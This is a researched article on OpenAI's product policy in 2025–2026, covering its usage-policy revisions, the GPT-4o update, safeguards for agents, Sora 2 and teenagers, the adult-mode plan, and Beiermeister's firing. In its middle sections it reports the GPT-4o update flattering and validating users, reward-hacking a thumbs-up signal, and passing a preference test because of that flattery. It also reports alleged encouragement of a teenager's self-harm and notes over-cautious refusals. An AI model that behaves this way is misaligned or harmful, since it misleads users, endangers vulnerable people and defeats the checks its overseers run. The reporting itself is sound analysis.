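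A single worldwide rule is easier to explain and enforce than one that depends on where the customer is, but it can also cover far too much. The October wording bars customers from using OpenAI's services to evaluate individuals based on their social behaviour. Read literally, that would stop a teacher from using ChatGPT to help grade pupils on class participation. OpenAI surely doesn't close accounts for this, but only because its reviewers can tell a teacher from a government that ranks its citizens.

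This revision also fits Fuller's account of how his team starts from regulation.

### October 2025: three lists become one

Before October 2025, OpenAI's rules depended on how someone used its models. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in the terms of online services, describes the rules from January 2024 in its memo *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024). One list applied to everyone, and a second applied to people who built tools with the API or made their own GPTs. A third governed the GPT Store, where users share those GPTs, and banned profane names and GPTs meant for "fostering romantic companionship".

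The October revision replaced all this with one list. OpenAI had posted the new text on its website by 3 October, nearly four weeks before it took effect on the 29th, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed until then. A false rumour then circulated that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* recounts that the betting platform Kalshi helped to spread the rumour with a post on X, which has since been deleted.

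The wording had changed. The old rule barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional" and without telling people about the use of AI and its limitations. The new one barred tailored advice "that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It no longer gave financial advice as an example or required telling people about AI. "Involvement" is also looser than "review", since a doctor who designs a questionnaire is involved in the advice without reviewing any of it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* also noted that older versions did not refer to a licence.

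The licence wording probably has a legal explanation too. Several American states had begun passing laws about AI and licensed professions. Baker Donelson pointed to an Illinois law against AI therapy without a licensed professional, and to a California law, due to take effect in January 2026, against suggesting that an AI product holds a medical licence. The firm added that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had made a similar change in August. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI wanted protection from lawsuits. "It's just a shift in liability," the lawyer Oliver Roberts said in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, adding that nobody knew whether it would be enough. Both explanations could be right, because a company that updates its terms to reflect a new law can also cite those terms in court.

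*No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* concludes that the rules were "still the same". For medical advice that is close enough. For the list as a whole it is wrong, if the copy of the January text is reliable, because several rules for people who build tools disappeared:

- A ban on facilitating payday lending. The neighbouring ban on gambling for real money stayed.
- A ban on tools aimed at children under 13.
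- A duty to make chatbots disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. OpenAI had cited that duty in its April report as part of its usage policies.
- A ban on tools that may be inappropriate for minors, including any with "sexually explicit or suggestive content".

Some of these may have moved to other documents, or OpenAI may have thought that broader rules covered them. For instance, a chatbot that pretends to be human could break the general rule against deceit.

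The fourth change matters most for what came later. The old rule treated sexual content as unsuitable for minors, with an exception for science and education, and applied even to tools meant for adults. This in effect prevented developers from building an erotic chatbot for adults. The new rule forbids exposing minors to sexual content. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* likewise bars developers' tools "targeted at minors" from allowing the creation of sexually explicit or suggestive material. A developer could therefore allow such material if its customers were all in fact adults.

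Beiermeister's team was responsible for a rulebook that allowed for adult content, and the text was public about a week and a half before Altman promised erotica for adults on 14 October. This does not show that she approved of his plan. She may have had little to do with the line on adult content, and letting outside companies sell erotic fiction to adults is a different decision from adding it to ChatGPT, which many teenagers use.

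The October revision also expanded the rules on children, gathering eight bans under a separate heading where the January list had mentioned children only in scattered places. Loosening the rules for adults is consistent with tightening them for minors, since both changes replace a rule about content with one about who sees it.

The ban on political campaigning remained through both revisions. The January version singled out campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups, and the October version added foreign and domestic election interference. According to its April report, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for targeted political persuasion and barred developers from building tools that impersonate candidates or local governments. OpenAI had already barred applications for political campaigning in January 2024, around or before the time Beiermeister arrived, so the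 ban probably doesn't reflect the influence of two former Meta elections specialists.

### The GPT-4o update and the checks before a launch

The flattering model that Frazier asked Fuller about was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a post-mortem on 2 May, it acknowledged that the model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

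OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that show which of a model's answers were better. For this update, it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

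OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests gave good results. OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it couldn't measure what they had sensed. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

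The main lesson is that users liking a model isn't enough evidence to launch it. The small trial measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery, so the model's flattery helped the update pass. Only the testers' impressions pointed to a problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. It promised to let such impressions stop future launches even when the numbers look good, and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to hold it back.

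In its April report, published ten days before the update, OpenAI had described a more extensive review procedure. A group of senior leaders from across the company reviewed the safety tests and mitigations for "frontier models and other significant launches", and made recommendations to management. This depended on someone recognising which launches were significant. A committee of the board oversaw the company's decisions about risk, and in some circumstances a joint board with Microsoft, its largest partner, also reviewed launches. OpenAI didn't say in the post-mortem whether any of these bodies reviewed the GPT-4o update, but it did say that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change.

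Product policy doesn't appear to have been responsible for this failure. People who train and test models run the checks described in the post-mortem. The usage policies couldn't have helped, because a user who receives too much praise hasn't broken them. The relevant rule was in the Model Spec, where OpenAI had instructed its models in February 2025 not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI had no test for whether they followed it.

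Still, Fuller didn't tell Frazier that he was asking the wrong team. If product policy's list of risks covered only new features, the team could easily have missed a change to an existing model's personality. That would explain how Fuller could sincerely think the procedure had always worked.

### Rules for an assistant that acts

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent uses its own browser to fill in forms, send emails and buy things, so it could cost a user money by making a mistaken purchase, which is harder to undo than a bad answer.

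OpenAI had anticipated part of this problem in its rules for other companies. In January 2024 it had barred people who built with the API or made GPTs from taking unauthorised actions on a user's behalf, as Open Terms Archive recorded. With the agent, it was selling a product of its own that took actions for people, and it built in several controls over what the agent could do without permission:

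- The agent asks before doing anything with real consequences, such as making a purchase.
- For some sensitive tasks, including sending emails, the user has to watch it work.
- It refuses certain high-risk tasks altogether, such as bank transfers.
- The user can take over the browser to type in a password, and the agent doesn't see what they type.

These controls protect users from the agent. Confirmations don't stop a user who intends fraud, because that user will confirm every step. The written guidelines, which ban fake storefronts and false reviews, are meant to protect everyone else from users.

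Product policy almost certainly wrote at least part of the guidelines, because they apply the usage policies to a new product. The controls closely resemble the mitigations Fuller described, and members of his team may well have proposed some of them, but OpenAI didn't say who did. A third set of safeguards clearly came from elsewhere. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology under the Preparedness Framework and added protections against its use for weapons.

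### Sora 2 and other people's faces

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a social app in which people could make short videos from a written description, share them and scroll through everyone else's. By August, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* already covered the feed of the earlier Sora. It prohibited intimate images of people who hadn't consented, targeted harassment, the glorification of terrorism, and attempts to hide that a video came from AI.

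OpenAI set stricter rules for realistic videos of real people. In April, its policy had been to let public figures opt out of being depicted in images made by its models. For Sora 2, OpenAI required people to opt in. Anyone who wanted to appear in videos had to record themselves once, moving and speaking, so that the app could verify their identity and capture their appearance. They then chose who could use this likeness, which OpenAI called a cameo. They could later withdraw permission and delete any video that included them, even one made by someone else. The app blocked other depictions of living public figures.

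Under the old system, a politician had to discover that OpenAI's models could depict them and then object, whereas the new one required no action from them. The usage policies also gave people more protection. The January list banned impersonating someone without consent or legal right. The October list bans using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which covers a realistic video of a neighbour shoplifting even if nobody pretends to be the neighbour. OpenAI had published that wording by 3 October, three days after Sora 2 came out. The timing suggests that OpenAI had the new app in mind, though the changelog mentions only the merging of the lists.

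The cameo rule's first gap was that dead people can't record themselves. OpenAI had allowed videos of historical figures, and users soon made insulting ones of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, after King's estate complained, OpenAI stopped the app from depicting him and said that representatives of other historical figures could request the same. This brought back the opt-out for dead people. Fuller's nudity rule at Meta had much the same problem.

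Copyright went worse, because at launch Sora 2 could generate well-known cartoon and film characters unless their owners had objected. Within days Altman promised the owners more control, closer to the system for people's faces. The launch policy fit poorly with OpenAI's January 2024 rule that developers not use third-party content without permission, though lawyers could no doubt distinguish the two cases. If product policy's risk assessment for Sora 2 listed objections from film studios, either the mitigation was too weak or someone accepted the risk. OpenAI hasn't published the assessment, so it is impossible to say which, or whether Beiermeister's team wanted a stricter rule.

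The app also had less controversial safeguards. Videos carried a visible moving watermark and hidden data about their origin. OpenAI had already been adding this data to its images and videos before Sora 2, in a standard format called C2PA that other companies can read. Teenagers had a default daily limit on how many videos they could see in the feed, and stricter settings for cameos.

### Teenagers

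In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It announced parental controls within a few days and released them on 29 September.

The controls work by linking accounts. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the other has to accept. By default, ChatGPT then shows the teenager less graphic content and fewer viral challenges, and limits sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn this protection off. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off voice conversations, image generation or its memory of earlier chats.

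Parents can't read their teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can alert the parents. The alert contains only what the parents need to keep the child safe. This is a reasonable compromise, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything will probably stop confiding in ChatGPT or open another account.

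That second account is the scheme's weak point. The controls protect teenagers who agree to the link, and a teenager can end the link at any time, though the parent is told. A 15-year-old who has claimed to be 21 and never mentioned ChatGPT at home is not covered.

OpenAI addressed this in the Teen Safety Blueprint, published on 6 November, which is part plan and part proposal to lawmakers and other companies. OpenAI argued that AI companies should estimate which users are under 18, give them a safer version, and use that version whenever they are unsure. It also called for parental controls and for product design based on research into young people's well-being. OpenAI was already building much of this, so a law requiring it would have cost OpenAI less than it cost competitors who hadn't started, though that doesn't make the proposals bad. Documents meant to influence legislation are typical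 of global affairs, so product policy may have supplied only some of the content.

OpenAI then added the under-18 principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to the Model Spec on 18 December. It told its models to put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, such as giving the user as much freedom as possible. The models should encourage teenagers to turn to people they trust offline, and treat them as teenagers, not adults, without talking down to them. They should also be open about what they can do and the fact that they are AI. OpenAI had asked the American Psychological Association for comments on a draft.

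The principles matter most where ChatGPT would answer an adult differently. An adult may ask it to play a jealous lover in a story, but if a 14-year-old asks for the same, it should explain that it can't play a romantic partner and perhaps offer to help with the story in another way. It should also be more careful with teenagers about extreme diets, and shouldn't help them hide dangerous behaviour from their parents.

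The usage policies had already forbidden sexual roleplay with minors, but a rule for the model protects a 14-year-old better, because a child that age is unlikely to have read the policies and OpenAI would gain little by punishing one. The product policy team's knowledge of youth safety may well have informed the principles, and Beiermeister had worked on the subject at Meta, but OpenAI credited neither the team nor her. She may not have been at work that month, since press reports say she was on leave before OpenAI fired her in early January.

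All these safeguards work much better if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. If an account wasn't linked to a parent's, OpenAI had to rely on what the user had said about their age and on age prediction, which it was still introducing.

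## What was adult mode, and why did Beiermeister oppose it?

Adult mode was to be a ChatGPT setting for erotic stories and sexual conversation, open only to users OpenAI had confirmed were adults. It relied on the same age checks as the new safeguards for teenagers, but mistakes would have been more serious, because a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would have had access to a chatbot that talked about sex on request.

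Altman announced the plan on X on 14 October 2025 and gave December as the date. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* recounts that he presented it as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company now had new tools and had dealt with the serious problems, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". In the same post he promised a ChatGPT that would act like a friend if the user wanted one. Few people argued about this feature, although a chatbot that acts like a friend and also writes erotica comes close to acting like a partner.

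The next day, Altman wrote that the post had blown up "on the erotica point" much more than he expected, and that he had meant erotica as one example of more freedom for adults, according to TechSpot. He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported. The company would still refuse things that harm other people and treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

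The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes frustration inside the company because Altman had given employees no warning of his announcement. OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only hours before. In the routine Fuller described, product policy helps to list the risks while a product is still an early idea. Staff may well have done some of that work for adult mode, since the idea was not new, but any objection they raised after 14 October came after Altman had publicly promised the product and the month of its release.

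OpenAI planned to allow erotic text at launch, but not erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the result would be "smut rather than pornography", as quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. She added that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. The limit to text was an important mitigation because it ruled out fake nude pictures of real people, but OpenAI would have needed another way to stop users from generating a written sex scene about a named colleague.

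OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, postponed it again, and shelved the project in March. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content.

### What the Model Spec already said

OpenAI had been considering something like adult mode for well over a year. In the first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow "NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". It used NSFW ("not safe for work") to cover profanity and extreme gore as well as erotica. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that people should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allow. She ruled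 out deepfakes and said OpenAI was not trying to make AI porn, though she acknowledged that this depends on how porn is defined.

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec barred the model from generating erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where it was appropriate. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user quoted that sentence and took it to mean yes. Another replied, "So … No?" Both readings are fair, because "creative" could cover nearly all erotic fiction or only the occasional love scene in a serious novel.

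According to another passage from the Spec, posted in the same thread, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". OpenAI was looking for a way to let them generate erotica and gore in suitable settings, while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. So when Altman posted in October that OpenAI would ship this in about ten weeks, he was moving ahead with something the company was already exploring, not reversing its position.

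The Spec did not change to match the post. In the version of 27 October 2025, two weeks later, OpenAI absolutely banned only sexual content involving minors, and said it had kept the list of absolute bans that short to "maximize freedom for our users". But it still allowed erotica only in specific circumstances, such as educational, medical or historical ones. OpenAI could easily have rewritten that rule for confirmed adults, but it was hard to confirm who was an adult.

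### The case for adult mode

The 34-year-old romance novelist is the easiest case. She wants a scene between two adults, the kind any bookshop sells, and writing it harms nobody. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* asks why a story that a chatbot writes for a consenting adult should be treated differently from a romance novel on the shelf. A company that refuses is making a moral choice for hundreds of millions of people who didn't ask it to. Fuller, who was on Beiermeister's team, had made a similar argument about legal adult content a few months earlier.

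Refusing also has less obvious drawbacks. A model trained to avoid erotica will probably respond too cautiously to related requests, such as a question from a couple whose sex life has changed after an illness, or a scene for a novel that includes sex but isn't mainly about it. Many users had complained that the old ChatGPT was stiff even about mild romance.

Many people wanted this kind of product. Fortune (2025) cited a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. It also cited the investment firm Ark Invest, which found that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Ark Invest's figure is better evidence of demand, since people who use chatbots for companionship or therapy may not want erotica.

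They could already get it elsewhere. Replika and Character.ai marketed their chatbots as companions, and Elon Musk's xAI had added a highly sexualised anime character called Ani to its chatbot, Grok. I think the best argument for adult mode, though Altman didn't put it this way, is that adults who can't get it from ChatGPT go to another company that may take less care. If OpenAI's safeguards are better than its rivals', moving those users to ChatGPT makes them safer.

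The argument works for people who would otherwise have opened Grok, but not for the much larger number who would never have installed a companion app and who have ChatGPT open all day for email and homework. Fortune (2025) also noted that the companies that offered sexual AI early ran into legal trouble and harmful abuse, so the market didn't prove that anyone had worked out how to do it well.

Altman also suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI was expecting to lose billions of dollars in 2026. This financial incentive doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

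Someone could accept nearly all of Altman's case for adult mode and still oppose the launch. He argued that adults should decide for themselves, which is a moral claim, and that new tools had made it safe to let them, which is a factual one. As far as outsiders can tell, Beiermeister disputed the factual claim.

### Her objections, at second hand

The public knows about her objections from people who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal, not from any document she wrote. Her statement to the paper only denied the allegation of discrimination.

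*OpenAI Executive Who Opposed 'Adult Mode' Fired for Sexual Discrimination* (Stephens, 2026) quotes the Journal's report, which says Beiermeister told colleagues that OpenAI's defences against "child-exploitation content" were too weak and that it could not keep adult material away from teenagers well enough. The Journal's sources also placed her in a wave of people who came from Meta in 2024 and saw themselves as changing tech companies from the inside, though that description may have come from an admirer.

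Reports are less clear about her third objection, that the feature would harm its users. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* reports that she warned of "potential harms from the feature" but doesn't specify them. *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, specifies user well-being and words the concern as though she had voiced it publicly. In the passage Stephens quotes, the detailed worry about unhealthy attachment comes from researchers at the company who had studied it. She probably shared their worry, but nobody has published her reasons.

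Her warning also became stronger as outlets retold it. TechRadar wrote that she warned keeping teenagers out would be far harder than executives seemed to believe, but the quoted passage doesn't include that criticism of the executives.

It is unclear whether Beiermeister wanted OpenAI to drop adult mode or delay it until the age check worked. Her two objections about safeguards sound more like reasons to delay, because OpenAI could have answered them by improving the safeguards.

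### Telling a teenager from an adult

Her claim about teenagers is the easiest of the three to test, because it concerns a system with an error rate.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, soon after firing Beiermeister. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the software uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. A help page from late 2026, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. None of these signals proves a user's age on its own. Someone who stops using ChatGPT during school hours and asks about quadratic equations is probably a teenager, but could be a maths teacher.

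If the software estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies much the same content limits as parental controls do, including the limit on sexual roleplay. It also applies them when the estimate is uncertain or there isn't enough information to make one. The estimate can change later, so an account may lose the adult version even after having it for a year.

The software can make two kinds of error. One is mistaking an adult for a teenager, which happened often enough after the rollout that TechRadar ran a story headlined *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. The adult can fix this by sending a selfie or, in some countries, a government ID to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Some users resented this because of privacy concerns. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

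The software may also mistake a teenager for an adult. This error goes uncorrected because the teenager has no reason to complain, and OpenAI doesn't show the age verification option in the settings of an account it already treats as adult. OpenAI defaults to the safer version only when the age estimate is uncertain, so the default doesn't protect a teenager whom the software classifies as an adult with high confidence.

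In March 2026 the Journal reported how often this second error happened. At one point the system had misread minors as adults about 12% of the time, and around 100 million minors were using ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The multiplication is simple:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

The software would have treated 12 million minors as adults in a week. That many could have reached erotic chats only if the 12% rate applied to all 100 million minors, including teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up and get the safeguards automatically. The accounts OpenAI tested would also have to be typical, the rate could not have improved before launch, and there could be no further age check before erotic chats. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its first row uses the reported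 figures, and the changes in the other rows are invented.

| Assumption | Minors per week |
|---|---|
| 12% of 100 million, with no other barrier | 12 million could get in |
| Half gave their real age, and the 12% applies only to the rest | 6 million could get in |
| As in the row above, and one in ten of those goes looking for erotica | 600,000 would get in |
| OpenAI cuts the error rate to 2%, with no other barrier | 2 million could get in |

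OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system is ever foolproof. Both claims may be true, but with 100 million minors, even an error rate of one in a thousand would let 100,000 of them through. A smaller company using the same software would let through far fewer.

OpenAI could catch more teenagers by setting the software to classify more users as minors, but this would also misclassify more adults. If 700 million adults used ChatGPT each week and the software wrongly put 5% of them in the teenage version, that would be 35 million adults, alongside the 88 million minors it identified correctly. Adults would make up more than a quarter of the people in the teenage version, and stricter settings would add more. OpenAI is relaxing its rules to treat adults like adults, so it will not want to make the settings much stricter.

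The Journal's 12% figure, as other outlets relay it, isn't broken down by age. A defender of the plan could argue that many of the 12% were probably 17. Someone three months short of 18 behaves much like a first-year student, and mistakes about them are much less alarming than mistakes about 13-year-olds.

The better reply is that Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults. If everyone had to show ID before switching adult mode on, the ID check would still stop a teenager whom the software mistook for an adult, and the 12% would hardly matter. A selfie is weaker than an ID because it only produces another estimate of age. Teenagers can also borrow an older brother's licence, but that takes more effort than lying about a birthday. Press coverage of the 12% mostly treats age prediction as the only barrier, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI planned a second one for everybody. If it didn't,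 Beiermeister's objection looks right, but if it did, the 12% isn't enough to tell whether she was.

Even a very low error rate might not have satisfied parents, because they would see only what was on their own child's phone. Roytburg (2025), in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*, reported that the investor Mark Cuban thought parents would abandon ChatGPT the moment they believed their children could access the erotica.

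Keeping teenagers away from adult material also requires that the teenage version work. OpenAI relaunched that version in August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens, which uses no romantic language and enrols every under-18 the company can detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some guardrails worked but others failed (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for an hour on an account linked to a parent, and the parent got no alert. OpenAI had the right age for that account and still missed what it had promised to catch, but the failure was in alerts rather than sexual filters, so it bears only indirectly on Beiermeister's objection.

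### Child-exploitation content

There is no number for assessing this objection, and its wording is ambiguous. "Child-exploitation content" could mean stories that ChatGPT writes, images that people upload, or both. If Beiermeister meant OpenAI's detection in general, the weakness already existed and adult mode would have made it worse.

While ChatGPT avoids nearly all erotica, the ages of characters in a sex scene don't matter, because it can refuse either way. Once it may write erotica about adults, it has to determine whether the characters are adults. The Model Spec's example of a forbidden request mentions a high-school freshman, so the character is clearly a minor, but a request about "two students" is ambiguous. In a roleplay that lasts for hours, hints about a character's age may come one at a time. Hash-matching doesn't help, because the model is generating new text.

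According to The Decoder, OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes involving children or a lack of consent. That supports Beiermeister, although it comes from the same newspaper's reporting and possibly from some of the same people.

Steven Adler, a former colleague who once led product safety at OpenAI and left in 2024, offers independent support. On 28 October 2025 the New York Times published his essay *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica.'* It describes a 2021 customer whose text adventure game used OpenAI's model to continue players' stories. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd, including some that involved children or violent abduction. Players usually started these, but the model's output sometimes led the story there. OpenAI then banned erotic uses.

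Today's ChatGPT is much better than the models of 2021 at following a rule about what not to write. But it still matters that the problem appeared in plain text, in a product nobody had built for it.

Twitter met a similar difficulty in 2022, when it was considering letting people sell adult content by subscription. It asked 84 employees to test the idea, and they concluded that Twitter could not "accurately detect child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity at scale". Platformer's *How Twitter’s child porn problem ruined its plans for an OnlyFans competitor* reports that this finding derailed the project. Twitter's problem involved photographs and videos of real people, and Grok's involved users getting it to undress pictures of real people. OpenAI's plan allowed only text, which avoided the worst of what happened to both companies but left the trouble with fictional ages.

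### Would it have harmed the users?

OpenAI employees listed several risks for adults: compulsive use, a drift towards increasingly extreme content, and sexual chats crowding out real relationships. The Expert Council also worried about emotional dependence.

The most useful study is a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and spend less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT more. Both are plausible, and each could reinforce the other.

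Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to a New York Times investigation that the MIT Media Lab has reproduced. One idea from the study was to suggest a break to users in very long sessions. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports came in that some users had been badly affected.

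That investigation, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that serious harm can happen, but not how often or whether ChatGPT caused it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1.2 million people if 800 million use it. Half a million showed possible signs of psychosis, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

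None of this is evidence about erotica. The idea that sexual content would worsen some people's excessive attachment to ChatGPT is a guess, though a sensible one, given how sex affects attachment between people. The effect may also depend on the kind of erotica. A novelist who asks for a sex scene and pastes it into her book is using ChatGPT very differently from someone who has sexual conversations every night with the same affectionate character that remembers their day. OpenAI's comparison with romance novels fits only the novelist's use. If Beiermeister was worried about attachment, a version of adult mode that wrote fiction but refused to play a lover would have addressed most of that concern, but it would also have lost many of the users who wanted the feature.

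### Altman's new tools, and Adler's reply

OpenAI published its main evidence for Altman's factual claim on 27 October, thirteen days after he made it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The MIT lab also found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, so the improvement was real.

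The 65% to 80% reduction in bad responses still doesn't establish that relaxing the rules was safe. It leaves 20% to 35% of those responses in place, and it measures what ChatGPT writes rather than how people fare after months of reading it. OpenAI had also achieved the reduction while the restrictions on erotica were still in place.

Adler's essay appeared the next day. He complained that Altman had offered hardly any evidence, and he wanted the company to prove that it had fixed the problems. He didn't think erotica was bad in itself, and he accepted that OpenAI might have made progress. He thought OpenAI's new estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning were a start, but without figures for earlier months, nobody could tell whether things were getting better. He asked OpenAI to publish such numbers on a regular schedule, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with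 some of theirs.

This seems a modest request. Adler had left OpenAI by then and couldn't know what its internal data showed, but neither could the public, which was largely his point. The trend he wanted would only have covered ChatGPT as it was, without adult mode. To learn the effects of adult mode, OpenAI would have had to give it to a few thousand adults with checked IDs, keep a similar group without it, and compare the two groups' sleep, friendships and dependence on ChatGPT some months later. Asking users whether they liked it would not have been enough, as the flattering GPT-4o had shown that April. A trial that long could not have fitted between mid-October and a December launch.

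## Why was Beiermeister fired?

Beiermeister went on leave some time before January 2026, and OpenAI fired her early that month. The Wall Street Journal broke the story about five weeks later, on 10 February, and other outlets repeated it. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), posted the next morning, is typical in that its three paragraphs come almost entirely from the Journal.

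OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Journal's sources. She responded, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." In a public statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said that she had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure was not related to anything she had raised at work.

The quoted statement doesn't mention discrimination. The public knows of the accusation because people told the Journal what OpenAI had said to her. Employers rarely discuss such complaints openly, because they owe some privacy to everyone involved and could face a defamation suit. But this also means OpenAI has never had to explain publicly what she allegedly did.

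In employment law, "sexual discrimination" usually means treating someone worse because of their sex, which might involve pay, promotion, work assignments or harassment. None of the coverage describes the alleged conduct, so an outsider can't judge whether a company would normally fire a vice president for it, even if it happened.

It is also unclear why Beiermeister was on leave. Employers often put people on leave while they investigate a complaint, but people also take leave because of illness, exhaustion or a new baby. If OpenAI imposed the leave, it probably investigated the complaint for some time before the dismissal. If Beiermeister asked for it, the leave may have nothing to do with the dismissal.

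Landymore invited readers to "read between the lines" of the mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started in early 2025, in which small groups of women from different parts of OpenAI discussed their careers. Landymore mentioned it alongside the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes and OpenAI's closeness to that administration. No reported evidence supports this insinuation, and no outlet has connected the programme to the complaint.

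### Two common mistakes

Some later accounts put the firing in February. That is the month of the Journal's report, and the dismissal came about five weeks earlier.

TechSpot reported that a male colleague had accused Beiermeister of discrimination. *Ryan Beiermeister OpenAI Case*, a post by Maverick-jkp on a site for programmers, mistakenly says that she filed a discrimination complaint with OpenAI's human resources department and that the company fired her shortly afterwards. The mistake may come from headlines. One that the post lists among its references says she was "fired on discrimination claim", which could be misread as a claim she made.

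This mistake matters legally and morally. The law forbids punishing people for complaining of discrimination, so an employer that fires a woman just after she makes such a complaint has a lot to explain. The same post also says that Beiermeister's termination letter cited performance and "cultural fit", which contradicts the reason the Journal's sources gave.

### How much does the timing prove?

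The suspicion of retaliation rests mainly on the order of events. Altman promised adult mode in October, Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed it, and by early January she had been fired. The launch was already late, and an executive who wanted the product released had a reason to want its most senior known critic gone.

But Beiermeister's job was to find problems with products. Anyone in that job will be arguing against something much of the time, so a dismissal for any reason is quite likely to come during an argument.

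How strongly the timing suggests retaliation depends on how often Beiermeister was in a dispute. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a head of product policy spends nine months of every year in open disagreement over some launch. A firing for an unrelated reason would then have a 75% chance of happening during a dispute, while a retaliatory firing would always happen during one. The timing therefore multiplies the odds of retaliation by only 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3. Someone who thought retaliation was 10% likely before considering the timing should now think it is about 13% likely.

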